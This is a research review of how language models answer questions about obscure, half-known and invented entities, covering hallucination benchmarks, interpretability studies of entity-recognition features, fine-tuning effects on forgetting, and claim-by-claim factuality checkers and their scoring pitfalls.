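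None of these scores measures accuracy on little-known entities. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough. Few people know the heating value of coal coke, for example, but coal coke itself is not obscure. The questions also come from authoritative publications, which may never mention a forgotten novel. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions on this test correctly, but its accuracy on questions about such a novel could differ, as could a model's tendency to guess.

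### Facts with more than one documented version

Tests with one stored answer also rely on sources agreeing. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called ElephantBench from facts on which sources disagree. They used language models to find contradictions between web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text, and to turn them into questions with at least two accepted answers. They kept 1,094 questions for which a web search found authoritative support for each answer and human reviewers raised no objection. One is about Mother Teresa's reported date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

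The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both versions on 52% of the questions and only one on 45%. It failed on just over 2%, meaning it gave neither version or added a wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did almost as well. Small models did far worse, and Qwen3.5-2B failed on 81%.

These results cast doubt on the old forecast that models would need 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to do well on rare facts. Kimi K3 has more than a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>), and it almost always produced at least one accepted answer. But many of the facts may be less rare than the pages they came from. Mother Teresa is famous, each version needed support from a source such as Wikipedia, and for every question at least one of the 32 models gave an accepted answer. A question about a self-published novel mentioned only on its author's website would not have been selected.

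The less common version of a fact is a better test of rare knowledge, because fewer pages give it. Pan and colleagues counted the pages in their collection that support each version. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the more common version was associated with a drop in failures of about 10 percentage points, but models mostly gave only that version. The same increase for the less common version was associated with a rise of about 15 points in the share of complete answers. A model's accuracy on a statement thus seems to depend on how often that particular statement appears in text, even among statements about the same subject. These are associations, since Pan and colleagues could not count pages in the models' own training text.

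An ordinary test can mark a defensible answer as an invention. If the stored answer is 26 August, a reply of "27 August" gets no credit. A novel with two reported publication dates would cause the same problem.

### Medical codes, where frequency hardly mattered

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were given phrases from 272 hospital discharge summaries and had to supply, from memory, the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each medical concept a number. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they produced did not exist in the catalogue's current US edition.

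Born and colleagues measured how often each concept appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries. This frequency had a correlation of −0.039 with the share of invented codes, so it accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. How often the exact phrase appeared made no detectable difference. The models invented codes most often for abbreviations such as MCV and RDW, which are routine blood measurements.

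This is weaker evidence against the importance of rarity than it looks, because the study measured how often concepts appear in hospital notes, while the models had to recall the concepts' codes. Training text may mention MCV thousands of times but rarely print its SNOMED code beside it. Kandpal and colleagues counted only documents containing both the question's subject and its answer, and by that measure the pairing of MCV with its code could be rare even though MCV itself is common.

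The measure of invention also leaves out codes that exist but belong to something else, which were the larger problem, at 41% to 56% of the answers. Rare concepts may have led to more of these errors without affecting the correlation. Born and colleagues also appear to have used raw counts, in which a few very common concepts count heavily, while PopQA uses the logarithm of page views. They work for a company that sells a rival coding system, and that system's output supplied many of the reference codes. This matters less for judging whether a code exists than for judging whether it is the right one.

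### Whether popularity is a cause or a proxy

Page views predict accuracy because people tend to write more about the subjects that others look up. The evidence so far suggests that the direct cause is text stating the particular fact, since removing such text from the training data made a model less accurate on well-documented facts. Kandpal and colleagues also tried counting the documents that mention the question's subject, with or without the answer. This count predicted accuracy over the whole set, but a subject's fame made no visible difference for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

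The popularity of a book or film helps predict a model's average accuracy over many questions, but it is a poor guide to whether one answer is right. A model can invent a minor character in a bestseller and still correctly name the author of a forgotten novel.

Factors other than the amount of text also affect whether a model answers correctly. Developers can repeat favoured sources such as Wikipedia during training, so a model may see one fact more often than another with equal coverage on the web. Some answers are easy to guess without any text about the subject. A model can also fail to recall a fact it has learned. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall*, describes experiments by Calderon and colleagues in which reasoning before answering recovered up to 65% of the unrecalled facts. On ElephantBench, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's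 share of complete answers by 14 percentage points but slightly lowered the share for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models.

It is still unknown whether adding training documents about the least-documented facts makes models more accurate on them. The retraining experiment revealed little about this because its model was too weak to answer questions about such facts. A better test would be to train a current model twice, changing only the number of documents about each of several hundred rare facts, from two in the first run to twenty in the second.

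## Real, half-known and invented names: when a model declines to answer

A grader needs no reference source to mark answers about an invented novel, because any specific detail the model gives is made up. The grader only has to decide whether the model answered or abstained. These questions measure whether a model can detect that it lacks information, but not how accurate it is about real things.

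### Names built from pieces of real ones

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) assembled 62,411 names of things that do not exist. They made technical terms by blending parts of words and swapping the results into existing phrases, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They named events, places and creative works by joining a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a rarer word such as "Wagner". They then searched Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, for each name in four styles of capitalization. They discarded every name with a match, which removed 28% of those generated.

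A name can be missing from Dolma and still be real. Jung and Gonen checked a sample of 2,260 names with a web search, which flagged 4.6% as existing, but leaving these out barely changed the results. A bigger weakness is that some of the names, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", read like mistakes. Two human raters scored how specific the names of events, places and works sounded, giving invented ones 2.6 out of 5 and rare real ones 3.6. Models may find such names easier to reject than a convincing title. Within the test, models invented details more often when a name was closer to a real one, though the correlation was only about 0.2.

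The hallucination rate in this test is the share of all questions on which the model failed to abstain. Abstaining is the only correct reply, so this is also the error rate. Six small open models were tested on the full set. On average, they wrongly treated the thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists. Gemma 3 12B accounts for much of both averages. Without it they would be about 10% and 23%, so the gap remains.

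Jung and Gonen tested 17 more models on parts of the set. On 1,200 invented names of events, places and creative works, some of the 23 models failed to abstain this often:

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it is |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 24% |
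| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% |

GPT-OSS 20B almost never answered that an invented thing existed, but it described most of them when the question was worded as if they existed. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. The largest Llama and Qwen models did worse than smaller ones from the same families, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

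Someone who asks for the plot of a novel implies that the novel exists. Asking the model first whether it exists should prevent some inventions, but the model can then wrongly doubt a real book, as when ChatGPT told Brown that there was no reliable evidence for his own book.

Models that abstain more on invented names tend to do so on real ones too. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the lowest hallucination rates of the six small models, but they also abstained relatively often on common real things, so their low rates are partly due to declining more often in general.

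A model can invent details even when it declines to answer. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found false or made-up details about related subjects in 11 of them. Qwen 3 8B, for example, correctly replied that there seemed to be no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", but then mentioned a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a plane in Atlanta.

### Whether invented names can stand in for rare ones

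If models treated invented names and rare real ones alike, researchers could study the long tail without reference sources. Jung and Gonen tested this by asking eight models the same kinds of question about real things with at most 15 matches in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare names and 0.31 with those on common names. The models also declined questions about invented and rare names in similar ways, for instance by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user meant something else. When they declined a question about something common, they more often accepted that the thing existed and objected only to the question, such as where it was located.

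Abstention rates on invented and rare names can be highly correlated across models and still differ. Suppose one model abstains on 90% of invented names and 50% of rare ones, and another on 60% and 20%. The two rates rise and fall together, but both models abstain 40 percentage points less often on rare names. A test with invented names would then rank the models correctly but overstate how often they abstain on obscure novels. Abstention rates also don't measure whether the models' answers about rare things are right.

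*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of gap. Its main test has 950 opening questions about real subjects in law, academic research, medicine and programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model writes two follow-up questions as the user, and the model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. A grader model then looks up the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. For programming, it grades each reply as a whole, checking for packages and functions that do not exist.

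| | Hallucination rate, all four fields | Wrong reference, research | Unsupported content, research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 39% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 54% | 28% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38% | 6% | 52% |

Web search nearly eliminated wrong references, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still cited real papers that did not support them. Fan and colleagues point out that titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details are mostly in the paper itself, often a PDF that the model could not open. In some cases error rates rose slightly with search, from 26% to 29% for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming and from 34% to 36% for GPT-5.2 in law.

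These rates count a true statement with a careless citation as a hallucination, so they don't measure the share of claims that are false. The grader is instructed to fail any citation with one wrong detail and any claim that its source only partly supports. It agreed with two human annotators on 97% of references and 88% of content judgements.

Outside programming, error rates also rose from one turn of a conversation to the next, and each model later repeated between 4% and 20% of its wrong references from the first turn. In programming the error rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

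### The half-known name

These results do not distinguish a model that invents details from one that tries and fails to recall a difficult detail. Fan and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions. In art and research, they used the same question templates for fabricated artworks and papers as for real but niche ones. The niche items were artworks by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For example, one question is about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another is about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", a fabricated work by an invented artist, Aisha K. Belmonte.

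The models tended to abstain on the fabricated items and to give wrong answers about the niche ones. This is more striking because any answer about a fabricated item counts as a hallucination, while an answer about a niche item may be correct. Bang and colleagues had similarly found in *HalluLens* that models could often identify entities that did not exist.

Fan and colleagues suggest that a fabricated item leaves no consistent trace in the training text, while a niche one leaves a few. These traces can make a name familiar without supplying the answer. They also give a guess some chance of being right, and ordinary scoring rewards such guesses. If so, models would handle half-known names worse than either famous or invented ones. For example, a model might recognize *The Magpie* as a Canadian novel from a few catalogue entries, and so answer a question about its dinner party even though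 none of those entries contains the answer.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Each group had only 50 questions, and nobody counted how often the niche items appeared in the models' training text. The made-up titles may also have been identifiable by their style. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" sounds more like a parody of an artwork's title than "Surface 6" does.

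GPT-5.2 declined to answer considerably more often with reasoning than without it, especially on niche items, while the DeepSeek models declined less often with reasoning. Fan and colleagues think that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of what it does not know. That may be true of GPT-5.2, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek's reasoning is less effective.

Models are much worse at rejecting invented names that resemble a family of real ones than at catching misspellings of real names. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some were mathematically impossible, and others named software packages that do not exist, such as "serde_ultra", a variation on the real package serde. The models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, but when a made-up name was not a misspelling, they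 invented details about it 94% of the time. Sixteen of the 17 wrote instructions for "dotenv-vault-lite", which nobody has published. MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. Such inventions can be dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name.

Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks. The hallucination rate on these tasks fell from 84% for models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those with at least 80 billion. For nonexistent packages and software features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out that a task contradicts a theorem, but whether a package called serde_ultra exists is an arbitrary fact that it can't deduce.

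This seems to conflict with the finding that models abstain on fabricated items. The two experiments differ in their models and subjects, but wording probably matters too. Dasu and colleagues found that phrasing a task as routine work instead of as a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 points. A request to use a package also presupposes that the package exists, as does the question "What is it?" in Jung and Gonen's experiment. A name such as serde_ultra is also half-known, in that the model knows the real package it resembles. Over-caution can't explain the difference, since the 17 models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 matching requests that could be fulfilled.

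### Features that mark a name as known

Some models contain an internal signal of whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They asked the model for facts about films, songs, cities and basketball players. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong.

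A model represents each word of a question as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that breaks each list into a small number of patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. For each feature, they measured how often it was active on the last piece of known names and subtracted the same figure for unknown names. For example, a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They picked the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types of entity, so that it had to work for films as well as for cities. They found a feature for unknown names in the same way.

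The best features were in the middle layers. The feature for known names was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the feature for unknown names was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The feature for unknown names was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

To find out whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model. They added a multiple of a feature's pattern to the model's internal numbers while it processed a question, and compared the result with the effect of random features:

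- **Strengthening the unknown feature** made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.
- **Strengthening the known feature** made the model decline slightly less often. Asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, it normally declined, but with this feature strengthened it invented an answer.
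- **Removing the unknown feature's direction** from everything the model could write to its internal numbers made it decline far less often.

The features also affected how the model looks up facts. Some of its components, called attention heads, normally copy information from the name to the place where the model produces its answer. Strengthening the feature for unknown names made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was known.

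This is good evidence that the features help cause abstention, although the researchers used strong interventions, about twice the usual size of the model's activations. They found the features in the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text, but the same features controlled abstention in the chat version. So the model could probably already recognize unfamiliar names before post-training, which only had to teach it to decline when given one. Google's post-training data included examples that encourage refusals.

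Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model declines to answer questions by default, and features for known entities suppress that default. When those features are active by mistake, the model invents an answer. The researchers could turn this invention on and off by changing the features' activity, and could make the model invent facts about a made-up person, Michael Batkin.

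Such a circuit could explain why a model answers questions about a half-known name. If the name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, but the model has stored little else about it, the model answers without the facts it needs. Nobody has shown this for obscure books or artworks. Ferrando and colleagues discarded every entity that was neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, which probably removed many of the half-known ones. Measuring the same features on niche artworks like "Surface 6" would be a more direct test.

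Ferrando and colleagues also saw similar but weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They tested only in English, but *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, found entity features shared by three languages. In Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still worked despite the error. The features therefore seem to track whether a name is familiar, not whether the model's stored information about it is true. All these models are small and date from 2024, so it is uncertain whether the much larger models of 2026 work the same way.

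The signal for "I don't know" depends on more than knowledge. In a later experiment in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, telling a Claude model to play a child increased this signal on a question it could normally answer. Asking a model to write as a particular character may therefore change how readily it abstains.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can teach a model to decline, so it can presumably also teach it to guess. Two groups tested this in 2024, and *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes their results. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model hallucinates more when its post-training examples contain more unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues found that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions imitate the replies in its unfamiliar training examples. If those replies were confident, the model will answer confidently,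 which suggests that developers should pair such examples with "I don't know" instead.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the first experiment on newer models. They asked a model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and kept only the facts it always got right (known) or never got right (unknown). They then trained it on 8,000 facts of each kind. For the main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on other known facts rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. This drop did not occur when they trained it on known facts alone.

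Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before training. Their experiment therefore measures forgetting, and does not contradict the idea that models also learn a habit of guessing.

To find the cause of the forgetting, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million places with realistic names, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points from its peak. After a million codes it had fallen by at most 4. With 10,000 places, the loss grew steadily with how closely the model's internal representations of the new names resembled those of real cities:

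| Type of name | Similarity to real cities (1 = identical direction) | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

In their explanation, similar names overlap in the model's memory, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to that overlap. Codes did little damage even though the model learned them just as completely, which a lack of storage space would not explain. The titles and authors' names of obscure books usually resemble others that the model already knows, so teaching it about thousands of obscure novels in this way could make it less reliable about better-known ones.

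Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, self-distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalizes the new model when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost as well, and the drop on old ones shrank from about 15 points to 2. The second remedy, training only the attention layers, also prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. It therefore suits developers who want to teach a style of answering without new knowledge. Both remedies also worked on ordinary instruction data, though only in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

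Further training in a specialist field can make a model abstain less often or more often. Jung and Gonen found that SaulLM 7B, a version of Mistral 7B for legal work, failed to abstain on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3, failed to abstain on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for its original. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training on unfamiliar facts, because the developers changed much else as well.

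## Checking a description claim by claim against reference sources

A language model's description of a real novel usually mixes true and false details, so rating the whole description right or wrong isn't very informative. Even a single sentence can contain both. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies of real people combined supported and unsupported information. Researchers therefore split a description into atomic claims and check each one against a reference source.

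### The steps

Most checkers work in roughly the same way:

1. Identify the person or work that the description is about, such as which of two novels called *Choke*.
2. Split the text into atomic claims. "Her second novel, published in 1931, takes place in Leith" becomes three.
3. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, with names in place of "her" and "the novel".
4. Fetch evidence for each claim from Wikipedia, the web or a document that the user supplies.
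5. Compare the claim with the evidence and give a verdict: supported, contradicted or not found.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score for the description, and average the scores over many descriptions.

A language model usually does the splitting, the rewriting and the comparison. Rewriting is easy to get wrong. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, point out that FActScore's method extracts "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. A search for that sentence could turn up anyone in the film. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, describe a checker that extracted "The chimney symbolizes an unreachable goal" from a model's essay on James Joyce's story "Araby". Nobody can check that claim without knowing which story the chimney is in.

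### Scoring one description twice

If a description contains *C* claims and the source supports *S* of them, then

factual precision = *S*/*C*

Min and colleagues average this score over all the descriptions a model writes, excluding abstentions. A model can therefore score highly by describing only people it can describe accurately, so they recommend also reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims per description.

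For an obscure subject, the score depends heavily on how the checker treats claims it cannot find in its sources. Suppose a model describes *The Lamps of Kerrow*, an imaginary novel by an imaginary author, Agnes Tull, and the only reference sources are a library catalogue and one newspaper review. The last column gives the truth, which the checker cannot see.

| Claim | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|
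| Agnes Tull wrote the novel | Supported | True |
| It appeared in 1934 | Supported | True |
| A firm in Leeds published it | Supported | True |
| The story takes place in a fishing port | Supported | True |
| The heroine keeps a lighthouse | Supported | True |
| The heroine's name is Margaret | Contradicted | False |
| It was Tull's first book | Contradicted | False |
| The heroine has a brother at sea | Not found | True |
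| A storm wrecks the harbour | Not found | True |
| The last chapter is a letter | Not found | True |
| The brother marries a nurse | Not found | False |
| The novel won a regional prize | Not found | False |

If the checker counts "not found" as false, factual precision is 5/12, or 42%. If it leaves those claims out, factual precision is 5/7, or 71%. In fact, 8 of the 12 claims are true, or 67%. From the sources alone, the checker can tell only that the share of true claims is between 5/12 and 10/12.

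FActScore and VeriScore both use the stricter rule, which counts every claim missing from the sources as an error. Leaving these claims out of the score assumes that they are true as often as the claims the sources confirm or contradict. That is probably too generous for an obscure novel, since a model is more likely to have learned the details that catalogues and reviews repeat. Publishing all three counts (5 supported, 2 contradicted, 5 not found) avoids both problems.

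Precision alone also favours short descriptions, because a model can give the author and the date and stop. SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, introduced a measure called F1 at *K*, which rewards coverage too. *K* is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

recall *R* = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1 at *K* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

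Here *P* is factual precision. With *K* set to 8, the description of *The Lamps of Kerrow* has a precision of 0.42, a recall of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.50. A description that gives only the author and the year has perfect precision but an F1 of 0.40, so it ranks below the first description, which contains invented details. If the sources document only five facts about the novel, no description can score above 0.77, even with no invented details.

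Researchers also choose *K* in different ways. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in all the models' answers to a type of question, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Either way, a model's score depends on which other models were tested. Rajendhran and colleagues print a recall formula that counts all claims, supported or not, so an invented detail would raise recall. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls *K* "semi-arbitrary" and, instead of using it, reports the number of supported claims alongside precision. This suits obscure subjects better because it doesn't assume every subject has the same number of documented facts.

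### From FActScore to MiniCheck

Min and colleagues first measured factual precision by hand. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and paid freelancers to check every claim against Wikipedia. When two freelancers checked the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. Biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average and cost about $4 each to check.

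They then automated the work. A language model splits the text into claims, a search program fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a grader model labels each claim as true or false. For each of the three systems, the best version of this checker came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but the best version differed between systems. The version that was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for Perplexity AI, a chatbot with web search. Someone testing a new model would not know in advance which version to trust.

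A grader can also get the total right while misjudging many claims. If 60 of 100 claims are true, and the grader rejects 10 true ones and accepts 10 false ones, it still scores the description at 60% despite making 20 mistakes. In tests by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT judged single claims better than a smaller grader did, but its totals were less accurate because most of its mistakes went in the same direction. A checker that ranks models well may therefore be poor at identifying which sentence in a description is false.

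SAFE searches the web instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites vague claims and drops those it classifies as irrelevant. Song and colleagues object that the relevance check drops some verifiable claims, and that Wei and colleagues tested SAFE only on biographies. Song and colleagues also found that SAFE splits text too finely. For example, it produced four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House, beginning with "Longwood House is a place".

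VeriScore, their replacement, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state and include the details needed to identify it. It ignores advice, opinions and fiction. Three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. (To save money, the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the bad claims.)

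Song and colleagues also had people check 320 claims against web search results. The reviewers found support for 55% and a contradiction for 3%. The other 42% were inconclusive, nearly all because the results did not mention some part of the claim. So when a checker of this kind labels a claim "unsupported", the search results have usually neither confirmed nor contradicted it. On these human labels, the best free version of VeriScore's grader had an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

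*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) separates claims that the reference contradicts from claims it doesn't mention. It also replaces free-form claims with triplets, such as (Agnes Tull, wrote, *The Lamps of Kerrow*), to stop claims from overlapping. For closed-book answers, its scores correlated with human judges' scores at 0.84, compared with 0.43 for FActScore. The comparison favours RefChecker somewhat, because the judges labelled claims in its format. Each question also came with a Wikipedia paragraph that answered it, which is rarely available for an obscure novel.

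Those checkers rely on large models, which makes them expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) trained a model with 770 million parameters to do only the comparison of claim and document. Of the 35,000 training examples, 21,000 came from an existing dataset, and GPT-4 helped to make the other 14,000. For some of these, it wrote documents in which a fact follows only from two sentences taken together, then rewrote them with one of the two missing, so that the fact no longer followed. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims:

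| | Balanced accuracy | Cost for 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| GPT-4, with each claim split further | 75.6% | $212 |

Splitting sentences into atomic claims barely helped GPT-4, and it lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by 1.4 points. In RefChecker's tests, triplets scored about 5 points higher than whole sentences, but free-form fragments scored 3.5 points lower. Splitting helps locate errors and give partial credit, but the evidence that it makes verdicts more accurate is weak.

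### Checkers since 2025

Newer checkers mostly try to do the same job with fewer steps. For a typical answer of 14 sentences, VeriScore calls a model 14 times to extract claims, runs 23 web searches and calls a model 23 more times to judge the claims. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, then extracts and judges all the claims in a single pass with an 8-billion-parameter model. Rajendhran and colleagues state that it is 6.6 times as fast, but their timings, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, work out to about 4.5 times.

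VeriFastScore's scores for single answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, and its average scores for 12 models correlate at 0.94. It gave the same verdict as VeriScore on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict on 18% and missed 15%. These figures don't measure agreement with people, and because VeriFastScore learned from VeriScore's verdicts, it may have learned its mistakes too.

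*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts with the whole sentence. A model lists the connections the sentence makes between names and dates, and draws them as a network. If everything in the network connects through chains of at most three links, the grader judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each link separately, and runs a new search for any link on which it found no evidence. This saves work because most sentences are simple enough to judge as a whole.

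In a test against human verdicts on 5,020 sentences from 380 model answers, ElementCheck had the best average score across five grader models, ahead of VeriScore and its faster successors. The extra search should help with obscure subjects, where a first search often finds nothing, but only if a relevant document exists.

None of these has fully replaced the older methods. *Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 in place of the original models. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) argues that researchers trying to make models more factual lack a common set of tests and a reliable measure, which makes their results hard to compare.

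### Where checking fails for obscure subjects

FActScore assumes that it is always clear whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. They work reasonably well for people with good Wikipedia pages but cause several problems for obscure novels.

The simplest case is that no page exists. The checker would then mark all 12 claims about *The Lamps of Kerrow* as "not found". Factual precision would be 0% under the strict rule, or undefined (0/0) if the checker left those claims out. Neither figure measures the description's accuracy, so the checker should report that it could not check the description.

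More often a page exists but leaves out a true detail. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by Perplexity AI that their freelancers had rejected. Seven concerned details that the relevant page would probably have mentioned if they were true, such as an actor's donations to charity. A missing detail is reasonable evidence against a claim only when the article is long. The freelancers had wrongly rejected three other claims. One of these, that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, was supported by Wikipedia's page on the newspaper but not by its page on Arbore. For more obscure subjects, the only support for a claim is more likely to be on a page about something else.

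Web search has the same limits. Song and colleagues found no evidence for or against the claim that Japanese people first saw tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, even after a long search. Much of a novel's plot would be just as hard to check without the book.

**Merged namesakes** cause the opposite error, in which a false description passes. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave models passages about these people and asked for one biography per name. For "Dick Hanley", Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters combined a swimmer born in 1936 with a namesake from American football who died in 1970. The resulting biography describes a man who never existed, but its factual precision is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

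Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, adds two steps. The checker groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, and links each group to the Wikipedia page that fits it best. It then checks the group against that page alone. Human judges scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways:

| | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |
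| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama 2 had a higher FActScore than Tulu 2 because it copied more of its text from the passages, but it mixed people up more often. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order, though its score for Llama 2, 86.4%, was eight points too high.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones may keep namesakes apart better, but the flaw is in the scoring, so it affects descriptions by any model. A text that combined the publication date of Stuart Woods's *Choke* with the plot of Chuck Palahniuk's would pass a claim-by-claim check. D-FActScore would catch the error if both novels have pages. If only the famous novel has one, the checker may link the description to the wrong book and then reject true claims about the obscure one.

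**Vague claims** also pass too easily. SAFE extracted the claim "All My Sons has key themes", which would be true of almost any play. Suppose the description of *The Lamps of Kerrow* had four more such claims, like "The novel has a central character", and the grader accepted them all. Factual precision would rise from 5/12 (42%) to 9/16 (56%), although the reader would learn nothing more. VeriScore's instructions exclude such claims, but Rajendhran and colleagues still found some uncheckable ones in the output of both VeriScore and VeriFastScore.

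Finally, a grader may reject a true claim because its training data didn't include the fact. Min and colleagues tested this by having graders judge claims without any documents. A grader based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model put Perplexity AI's factual precision at 37%, while human annotators put it at 71.5%. ChatGPT overestimated InstructGPT's precision, at 82% instead of 42.5%. When given Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT came within 7 points of the human estimates for all three systems tested. Today's graders can recall far more facts, but when a search finds nothing useful about an obscure novel, they too have to rely on their training, which may have included as little about the novel as the training of the model that described it.

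### How far to trust an alarm

Even a good checker produces many false alarms when most of the claims it checks are true. Let *f* be the share of claims that are false, *a* the share of false claims that the checker flags, and *b* the share of true claims that it passes. Then

share of alarms that are correct = *fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*))

Suppose a checker is right about 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, and checks 1,000 claims:

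| | 5% of claims are false | 40% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 45 of 50 | 360 of 400 |
| True claims flagged | 95 of 950 | 60 of 600 |
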